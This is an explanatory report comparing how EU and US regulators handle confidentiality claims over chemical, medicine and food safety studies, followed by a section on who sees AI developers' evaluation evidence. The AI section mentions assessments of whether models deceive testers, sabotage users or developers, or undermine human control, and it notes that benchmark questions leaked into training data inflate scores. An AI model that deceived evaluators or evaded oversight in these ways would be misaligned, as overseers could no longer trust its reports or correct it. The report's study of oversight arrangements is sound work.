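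| Who reviews claims | ECHA, all of them | EPA: all names of chemicals on sale, at least 25% of other claims | EMA | EFSA or a national authority |
| When protection ends | After six years for some names, otherwise never | After ten years for most claims, unless EPA extends them | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, but EFSA checks again before issuing its opinion |
| Full study reports | Not published | Open if EPA holds them, minus a few details | Published or released on request, with redactions | Published, with redactions |

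### Safety studies in the United States

The American counterpart to REACH is the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress overhauled in June 2016. Under the Act, companies cannot keep health and safety studies confidential, and the definition of a study includes the underlying data. They can withhold only details that would reveal how they make a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. If EPA held the 28-day rat study from the solvent example, a critic could ask for the whole report and find the data on the two rats with enlarged livers.

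But TSCA has no equivalent of REACH's "no data, no market" rule. A company that wants to sell a new chemical must give EPA the safety data it already has, but does not have to run a standard set of tests first. Someone looking up an ordinary solvent may learn more from a summary on ECHA's website than from an EPA file with no rat study.

EPA can require companies to submit unpublished studies, though this can take years. It issued a rule requiring this for 16 chemicals in December 2024. It has since delayed the reporting until May 2027 and may propose amendments, according to the *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

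### How EPA judges confidentiality claims

For information other than safety studies, a company has to declare that it keeps the information secret and that disclosure is likely to cause "substantial harm" to its competitive position. This standard is stricter than REACH's "potentially harmful". EPA's 2023 final rule, *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, sets out the procedure.

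Items that need no explanation include manufacturing processes, customers and suppliers, exact production volumes, precise uses and the full composition of a mixture. All but the manufacturing processes roughly match the four items presumed to be sensitive under Article 118(2) of REACH.

EPA has 90 days to review a confidentiality claim. It must review every claim to keep secret the identity of a chemical already on sale, and a representative sample of at least 25% of the other claims that companies must justify. When it agrees to keep a name secret, it publishes a generic name and gives the chemical a unique identifier. Readers can then tell when two studies concern the same chemical without learning what it is.

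Unlike ECHA, EPA also publishes a spreadsheet of its decisions, with a short reason for each. The first version, from December 2019, was not very informative. In a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, Denison complained that EPA had given the same boilerplate reason for 608 approvals. Except for claims about chemical names, readers could not tell what kind of information EPA had agreed to withhold.

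EPA's decisions have become much less favourable to companies since then:

| Decisions | Number | Approved in full | Approved in part | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published batch | 667 | 91% | 6% | 2% |
| All cases, June 2016 to April 2025 | 10,693 | 61% | 11% | 28% |
| October 2024 to April 2025 only | 464 | 32% | 25% | 42% |

The last row is the difference between the totals in two consecutive editions of EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It is approximate because EPA sometimes corrects old figures, and 464 cases is a small sample. EPA also changed how it counted in 2021. The fall in approvals is too large for these problems to explain, but the totals do not show whether EPA became stricter or companies submitted weaker claims. They are also hard to compare with the 85% of claims that ECHA accepted up to 2016, because one American case can contain several claims.

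EPA is well behind schedule. Subtracting the finished cases from the total on its page leaves 7,520 still under review in April 2025, which fits the 7,121 in its previous table, from six months earlier. The page itself gives 17,364, which must be a mistake. Only about 1,950 new cases arrived in those six months, so more than 5,500 of the open cases had probably been waiting for at least twice the legal limit of 90 days.

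EPA has also struggled to review confidentiality claims for the names of older chemicals. It extended its deadline from February 2024 to February 2026, and computer problems delayed some decisions in the meantime.

If EPA denies a claim, it gives written reasons, and the company can appeal to a federal district court. EPA must wait 30 days after notifying the company before releasing the information.

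### The ten-year limit

The 2016 TSCA amendments limited most confidentiality claims to ten years, and the oldest began to expire on 22 June 2026, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires. According to National Law Review, a company that wants an extension must apply at least 30 days before the expiry date and give reasons, and EPA must decide before the claim expires. EPA also posts lists of the expiring claims and the companies that made them.

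Many items that need no explanation are also exempt from the time limit. EPA still expects expiry to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027, according to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*.

A company that does nothing eventually loses its confidentiality protection in the United States but usually keeps it for good under REACH. This seems to be the best feature of the American system. A firm that has stopped making a product, or whose rivals worked out the secret years ago, has little reason to apply for an extension, so the information can become public without anyone challenging the claim. The drawback is the extra work for EPA, which already has thousands of overdue cases.

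### Clinical reports and the PTC and MSD judgments

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the EU. Companies send it clinical reports, which describe each trial's design, analysis and results in detail. The agency has released these reports on request since 2010, and in 2016 it began publishing them online after the decision on each medicine.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes clinical reports on medicines under its own policy. It suspended most of this publication in 2018 because of a staff shortage, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It resumed in 2023, starting with medicines that contain new active substances.

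Companies propose redactions and have to justify each one. EMA does not publish data on individual patients, and readers must agree not to use the reports to seek approval for a medicine anywhere in the world. That condition addresses Cefic's worry about foreign regulators, although EMA would have difficulty enforcing it against a company on another continent.

PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health went to court to stop EMA from releasing their reports on request. PTC's was a clinical study report on Translarna, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and MSD's were toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both companies argued that EMA should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole. The Court of Justice's Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion, largely agreed.

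The court dismissed both appeals on 22 January 2020. It held that an EU body may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality in some cases but never has to. If the body instead examines the report, a company that objects must identify the passages whose disclosure would harm it and explain how. A general complaint that competitors could learn from the report is not enough.

These judgments interpret Regulation 1049/2001, which also governs requests to ECHA for documents. The MSD case is especially relevant because it concerned toxicology reports. If ECHA did hold the solvent's rat study and decided to release it, the manufacturer could not block the release merely by arguing that study reports are confidential by nature.

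### Food and pesticides since 2021

The EU changed its food law partly because of the controversy over glyphosate. In 2017 more than a million people signed a petition that asked, among other things, for pesticide assessments to rely only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The resulting Transparency Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2019/1381) still allows companies' own studies but lets the public see them. It has applied since March 2021.

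EFSA now publishes the non-confidential version of an application, including the studies, soon after accepting the application as valid. It then has ten weeks to decide on the company's confidentiality requests. ECHA also publishes data before anyone has evaluated it, but a REACH substance may already be on sale by then. A new pesticide ingredient or food additive cannot be sold without approval, so outsiders can point out a flaw in a study before regulators decide whether to approve it.

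Under the general rules, a company can ask EFSA to withhold only four kinds of information:

- the production process;
- commercial links between the applicant and a producer or importer;
- sourcing, market shares and business strategy;
- the quantitative composition of the product.

A company that asks EFSA to keep information confidential must show that disclosure could harm its interests "to a significant degree", and it cannot withhold details of the process or composition that matter to the safety assessment. Separate rules for particular products add a few items to the list of what can be withheld, such as certain impurities in pesticides, but toxicity studies are not on the list. A pesticide manufacturer therefore has to let EFSA publish the report of a rat study, apart from any protected details in it, while a solvent manufacturer can ask ECHA to withhold even the summary.

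Information on the list can still become public, as in the Arysta case, where the emissions rule overrode the manufacturer's commercial interests. EFSA must also publish confidential information that forms part of its conclusions on foreseeable effects on health or the environment.

The Transparency Regulation does not give competitors permission to use what they read, and existing rights over the data remain. EFSA has been publishing full study reports for more than five years, a practice Cefic opposes for REACH. The fall in on-time assessments that Cefic reported concerns EFSA's workload and does not show that any company lost business because a competitor used its published study. Proof of such a loss would be much better evidence against extending the policy to REACH. The regulation required an evaluation of EFSA's performance by March 2026, with particular attention to the workload from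 advising applicants before they apply.

### Notifying studies before the results are known

Publishing every submitted study does not help if a company can test a solvent three times, as in the earlier example, and submit only the favourable result.

Food law requires companies and laboratories to notify EFSA of studies when the company commissions them. EFSA treats an application as invalid if it leaves out a notified study without a good reason, or if it contains a study that the company should have notified but did not. The company can correct the problem and apply again, but it loses at least six months. For renewals, EFSA also consults the public on the studies a company plans to run.

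*Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025) will apply a similar duty to REACH and other chemicals laws from 2 November 2027. A company will have to tell ECHA which chemical it is testing, the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the planned start and end dates. The laboratory will have to report the same study separately, so a company could not hide a test simply by failing to report it.

ECHA will keep the notifications confidential at first, but authorities will be able to see them immediately. Once ECHA receives the related dossier for a new data platform, it will publish the notification there, except for any element that is confidential in the dossier. This largely answers the objection that notification would reveal research plans.

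In the solvent example, a regulator would see three notified tests and one submitted result, and could ask about the other two. The public might not see all three, because the regulation provides for publishing notifications made "in the context of" a dossier, and a company could argue that a test it left out does not belong to any dossier.

The chemicals version is weaker than the food version in other ways too:

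- A company that fails to notify a study will face penalties set by each member state, but it will not lose access to the market. The lawmakers thought that changing the conditions for market access went beyond the purpose of the regulation.
- Laboratories outside the EU must notify studies only where an agreement with their country provides for it. The company that commissions the study still has to notify it, but ECHA would have no second report to compare.
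- ECHA will not consult the public on planned studies, because the number of studies would make this too burdensome.

The duty also comes late for REACH, because most older substances were registered by 2018 and the database will not show unfavourable tests that companies ran before then.

### A common platform with separate secrecy rules

The same regulation requires ECHA to build a common data platform on chemicals. It will bring together data that the European Commission and five EU agencies hold under dozens of laws, on subjects from pesticides to wastewater and toys. Besides safety dossiers, it will cover:

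- measurements of chemicals in water, air, food and human blood or urine;
- safe exposure limits set under different laws;
- chemicals found in products, and alternatives to the hazardous ones;
- regulatory action that is planned, under way or complete.

The platform will leave out most data on medicines. EMA will supply animal studies and environmental assessments for some active substances, such as those that persist in the environment, but not clinical data. The platform will also leave out the exact recipes of hazardous mixtures that companies give to poison centres, and notifications of finished cosmetics.

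The platform will keep an item from the public if the law under which a company submitted it does. If a manufacturer sells the same substance as a pesticide ingredient and as an industrial chemical, a reader might find a full rat study from the pesticide application next to a REACH dossier whose study summary is confidential. The platform will make such differences easier to notice.

Authorities will have access to all data on the platform, including confidential data, and ECHA must design the platform so that it can trace who has viewed the data. Authorities must respect the confidentiality decisions of the body that supplied the data, as Cefic wanted. They also generally cannot use one company's data to meet another company's legal obligations, so the platform should not give companies a new way to avoid paying for studies.

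Members of the public can still request access to documents, but they will have to send their requests to the agency responsible for the data, not to ECHA just because it manages the platform. The emergency exceptions also stay separate. For example, ECHA's power to disclose confidential REACH data in an emergency will not extend to data a company submitted under food law.

| Deadline | What should happen |
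|---|---|
| 2 November 2027 | Companies and laboratories start notifying studies |
| 2 January 2029 | The platform opens with a minimum set of data |
| 2 January 2032 | The Commission reviews the law, and EMA starts adding data from older medicines procedures |
| 2 January 2036 | ECHA finishes adding other older data |

Once a dataset is on the platform, ECHA will have 90 days to add new data that it receives for it.

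The regulation also lets ECHA commission its own studies. In cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask ECHA to verify evidence used in an assessment. The manufacturer must provide a sample free of charge, and ECHA must publish the results. This lets ECHA check a doubtful company study without relying on the company's report. Such checks will probably be rare, because the Commission can request them only in exceptional circumstances, and ECHA may test on vertebrate animals only as a last resort.

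### Will REACH's own publication rules change?

No pending proposal would change the two lists in Article 119. In 2020 the Commission promised a full revision of REACH, which it then postponed several times. Its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue the proposal. She said reopening REACH was not appropriate when companies needed legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

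The Commission can still make technical changes to the REACH annexes without a full vote of the Parliament and Council. In *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, Lorusso (2026) wrote in September that it was not yet clear which changes the Commission would pursue. The annexes determine which tests companies must submit, so changing them could add to the results and summaries that ECHA publishes. It could not make study reports public, because the publication rules are in the regulation's main text.

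Article 118, on access requests, is closer to being amended, but the changes would be mostly in form rather than substance. A separate proposal would move the rules on how ECHA is run from REACH into their own regulation. National governments' representatives endorsed a compromise text on 22 July 2026 and sent it to the Parliament. That text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would delete paragraphs 1, 3 and 4 of Article 118. Those paragraphs apply Regulation 1049/2001 to ECHA, require its management board to make the practical arrangements, and mention the right to go to the Ombudsman or the courts.

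Requesters would lose little, because the new text applies Regulation 1049/2001 to ECHA again, and that regulation already provides for complaints and court action. Companies could still seek review of a rejected confidentiality claim, under rules set by the management board. Article 118(2) would stay in REACH, so ECHA could still presume that disclosing the four kinds of information listed there would cause harm.

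## Who sees AI developers' evidence about what their models can do?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models also test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. There is no public database like ECHA CHEM for the results. Who sees them depends on an EU code of practice, US state laws and private agreements between developers and outside assessors. In most cases the developer decides what to withhold from the public, and no outside body has a clear power to reverse that decision.

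| Arrangement | Who decides what to withhold? | Can anyone overrule the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the EU's AI Office | Nobody, unless a national security law requires redactions | The AI Office can ask for more evidence |
| Public summary under the EU code | The developer | The code has no procedure for this |
| Public documents under California's SB 53 | The developer, on grounds listed in the law | Nobody in advance, but the Attorney General can sue over a breach |
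| METR's reports on Anthropic | Anthropic, within agreed categories since October 2026 | No, but METR can criticise a redaction publicly |
| Transluce's report on OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Weaknesses found in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI | No known procedure |

### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can meet those duties. The Code is voluntary, and a developer can comply with the Act in another way. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the American signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM,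 Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on capability evidence.

A developer that follows the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The developer may redact the report only if a national security law that applies to it requires this. Many leading developers are American, so American national security law could keep some evidence from the AI Office.

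In the Model Report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires all the test results relevant to those risks. The developer must also describe how it ran and scored each test, how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and, where the comparison makes sense, how the scores compare with people's. It must also outline the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, which competitors would want to know.

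The AI Office also receives some of the raw data. Suppose a developer lets a model try forty times to break into a simulated company network, and it succeeds six times. The developer must give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen transcripts of the attempts. Five random transcripts would have a 42% chance of including none of the six successes. But the Code also requires any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

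In this respect the AI Office is better placed than ECHA, which rarely sees raw data. The remaining transcripts stay with the developer. The developer must also keep a detailed description of its tests for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and show it to the AI Office on request.

Developers don't have to send a Model Report until they put the model on the market, and they often use a new model internally first, sometimes for months. The Code requires them to assess risks throughout development, but the AI Office may not see a full report until the developer is ready to sell the model.

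Under the Code, the AI Office must handle what it receives in line with Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission and other authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so an outsider could still request a Model Report under Regulation 1049/2001, which also governs requests to ECHA. The Commission would decide whether to release the report, and the General Court could review a refusal.

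The Commission's power to demand information or access to a model was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It is therefore too early to tell how closely the AI Office checks what developers send.

### What the EU public receives

The Code's duty to inform the public is much weaker. A developer must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. No summary is required if the model meets the Code's criteria for being about as safe as an existing safe model, or safer.

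In the hacking example, the developer could write that its model sometimes broke into a simulated network and that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. Readers would not learn that the model succeeded in six of forty attempts, or how hard the network was to break into.

The AI Office has the full report, so its staff could spot a misleading summary. However, the Code has no provision for them to review what the developer removed, whereas ECHA reviews registrants' confidentiality claims. The Code also does not require the developer to mark the removals or explain them to readers.

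### What California requires

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) makes publication the default. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because the threshold is based on computation, the law can miss an equally capable model trained with less. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

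A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. In that report, a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing such risks, update it every year and publish any changes within 30 days.

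The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe what kind of information it has redacted and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

A reader in California should therefore get a public reason for each redaction, which is what ClientEarth has asked ECHA for without success. But no official checks the reason beforehand. The Attorney General can sue large developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the law, which also prohibits false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, as LexBlog notes. Developers do not have to send the unredacted text to the state, so an official who suspected an unjustified redaction would first have to obtain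 the original.

Martinez points out in a law review article that the redaction clause covers only published documents. Developers often build and test models using other companies' confidential information, under contracts that forbid them to disclose it. A developer could therefore be allowed to remove this information from its public report but not from its report to the state.

California receives some evidence that the public cannot see. Large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which partly fills the gap in the EU code. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if death or injury is an imminent risk. The law exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act. According to the law firm DWT (2025), the state can share incident reports with the Legislature,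 the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

Under the EU code, a developer has two days to tell the AI Office about a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

So the EU regulator may hold the full text of a passage that California officials and the public can see only in redacted form, with a reason given for the redaction. The EU code gives the regulator more evidence than California does, but it gives the public weaker rights.

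New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What developers put in system cards

Developers were already publishing system cards before these laws, and they usually release one with a major new model. A system card describes the model's abilities, the tests for dangerous uses and the safeguards. It can also serve as the transparency report under SB 53. It typically gives scores and conclusions, with a few examples of the model's behaviour, but not the full set of test questions and transcripts.

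Some conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot check. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be much more capable than earlier models, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI, after interviewing the researchers involved. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Anthropic gave external reviewers more information.

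Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers from its models as a group. The February 2026 edition relied substantially on internal tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic summarised the results without publishing the underlying data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it had seen some of this data through other work but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

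This shows a limit of any rule about redactions. SB 53 requires a developer to explain why it blacks out a paragraph, but a developer that never puts the evidence in the public document has no redaction to explain.

An outsider can judge redactions more easily with access to both the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR (2026) assessed, among other criteria, the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the public reasons for them. METR could not undo redactions, but its assessment gave readers a second opinion on them.

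### The redacted evidence on AI research

The largest known redactions concern how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. If the effect is strong, models could gain dangerous abilities faster than developers and governments can prepare. METR studied this question at Anthropic for several months and published its findings on 5 November 2026.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined.

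Anthropic gave METR data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

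Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted parts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that could stop progress from speeding up further. METR reported finding no clear bottleneck, but readers cannot check how it reached that conclusion.

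This matters because another expert with the same hidden evidence might have reached a different estimate. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic's concern about competitors is also credible, since data that show why research is speeding up could help a rival do the same.

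METR's companion review shows how much access can matter. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company considered this figure more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

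In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Someone who had read only the public version could not have compared its wording with the estimate.

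METR's account of the agreement gives no indication that METR could appeal against a redaction. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. Legislators would then see the evidence, but the public might not.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's control over METR's publications has loosened, at least formally. Under an older arrangement, which covered a review published on 20 October 2026, the company could veto publication or redact any part of the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions, though they made minor changes to wording and method after the company's comments. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had little material that the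 company had not already chosen to write down.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, describes new terms. Six METR employees received company laptops, desks in the office and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. It compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the comparison is imperfect because bank examiners have legal authority and METR is there by agreement.

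Under these terms, Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

These terms are narrower than the right to redact "any non-public information" that applied to the November assessment. The broader right most likely applied because METR began that work before the new terms existed. Later reports may contain more evidence under the new terms, depending on how broadly Anthropic reads the categories. For example, much of the evidence about research speed could count as information about model design.

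Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic had. The programme that followed was more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

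The nonprofit laboratory Transluce has described its terms of access in the most detail. It will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read many transcripts from earlier tests and the models' unedited reasoning, which developers usually hide from customers. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

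OpenAI controls several steps of the work:

- It must approve the staff whom Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.
- It decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- It sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these meaningfully affected its conclusions.
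- It does not allow Transluce to publish any results on models that only OpenAI uses.

The last restriction could matter most. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the public report could not include the result, even if the finding contained no trade secret.

Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is a better route of appeal than METR has described at Anthropic, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and Transluce mentions no outside body that could decide a dispute. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

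Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, agreed to send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out four questions:

- whether training encourages a model to undermine human control;
- whether tests can bring out such behaviour;
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the model internally;
- whether anyone could detect it in the model's reasoning.

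Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Less than three weeks later, its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained about those limits, writing that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

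If Meinke's description is right, Apollo may be able to study the first question for one model but will struggle with the third. The dispute also shows that control over access can matter more than control over redactions, because an assessor has seen the gap a redaction leaves and can sometimes describe it, while an assessor who never receives the evidence may not know what is missing.

Other researchers had already criticised the programme as falling far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

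### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI have also withheld evidence of what their models can do. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, then the public on 5 December 2026 in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods.

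The companies said that the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer American cryptography standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

The case for secrecy is much stronger here than for most commercial information. A published method could help criminals or hostile governments read private messages before banks, hospitals and public bodies had replaced the vulnerable algorithms. Security researchers commonly tell those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. That is harder here because so many organisations have to change their systems, and they cannot tell from the statement which algorithms to replace first.

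The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that American officials had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. Outside cryptographers cannot test that judgement without the methods, and neither company has announced a publication date for them.

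## What would REACH's publication rules do with an AI capability report?

REACH does not cover AI models, so applying its publication rules to a capability report is an analogy. The analogy shows which rules would carry over to AI and which depend on something particular to chemicals.

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help a novice work with dangerous viruses. It asks the model 200 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Experts answer 60% correctly, and the developer had decided before the test that any model scoring higher would need extra safeguards. The model scores 66%. The developer adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests, writes a report and prepares to release the model.

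| Part of the report | Closest item in a REACH dossier | Treatment under REACH's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result (66%) | Result of a toxicity study | Always published |
| Instructions to customers on safe use | Guidance on safe use | Always published |
| Model's name | IUPAC name of a new hazardous substance | Published unless the regulator accepts a claim, which lasts six years |
| Summary of the method | Robust study summary | Published unless the regulator accepts a claim |
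| Prompting methods | Methods described in that summary | Published unless the regulator accepts a claim |
| Range for training compute (the computing operations used to train the model) | Total tonnage band | Published unless the regulator accepts a claim |
| Full transcripts and test questions | Full study report and its attachments | Offline; available on request if the regulator holds them and no exception applies |
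| How the filter works | Chemical safety report | Offline; available on request with redactions |
| Exact training compute | Exact tonnage | Withheld, and normally refused on request |

The developer could not keep the 66% confidential, just as a solvent manufacturer cannot keep a bad result in rats confidential. It could ask the regulator to withhold the summary of the method, arguing that competitors would copy an expensive test. If the regulator agreed, readers would see the percentage but have little idea what it measured. They might not know who the experts were, how the developer graded the answers, or whether the filter was on during the test.

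The tonnage rules suit compute well. Anthropic gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information, and a rival could use the exact figure to estimate a developer's costs. A range such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations would reveal less but still show whether a model is above the threshold in California's law.

The safeguards are harder to classify. The developer's instructions to customers can be published, like a registrant's guidance on safe use. But a description of how the filter detects dangerous requests would help people get past it, so it should be withheld, like the chemical safety report.

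Under REACH's rules, ECHA would publish nothing about some models. A company that uses a substance only for research or product development can file a type of dossier that ECHA does not publish. The AI equivalent is a model that only its developer uses. Secrecy about an experimental solvent does little harm because few people come into contact with it. But an internal model may be its developer's most capable and have access to much of the company's network, so copying this exemption would hide some of the most important evidence.

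### Could a published test help an attacker?

Article 119 allows secrecy only to prevent commercial harm. If the developer wanted to withhold part of the method summary because it explained how to handle a dangerous virus, that reason would not count under ECHA's tests. REACH's emergency exception would not help, because it only lets ECHA disclose confidential information. Regulation 1049/2001, which governs access requests, is better suited to AI here because it protects public security as well as commercial interests.

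*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It warns that some details could help malicious users, either by informing them or by drawing their attention to a possibility. Its examples include how to acquire a weapon, how to carry out a critical step in an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

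Such details are mostly in the questions and transcripts, which REACH's rules would keep offline anyway. The headline result is less hazardous, but an attacker could learn from it which model is worth trying. That matters most for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot recall or add filters to copies that other people already have. A rule that results must always be published would therefore need an exception, or at least a delay while the developer puts safeguards in place.

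The evidence on misuse consists mainly of precautions researchers have taken. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of making open models safer by filtering their training data, published its prompts but removed text related to biological threats "in an abundance of caution". Documented cases of an attacker using a published evaluation are hard to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker would have little reason to reveal the source.

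### Do published questions spoil a test?

ECHA can name the guideline for a toxicity test without making the test less reliable, because publication doesn't change how a rat responds to a chemical. But developers train language models largely on text from the web, so a model may learn the answers to any test posted there.

Suppose a later model can answer half of the 200 virus questions without having seen them. If 60 of the questions, with their answers, are in its training data, it gets those 60 right plus half of the other 140. It scores 130 out of 200, or 65%, which is above the 60% threshold although its real ability is below it.

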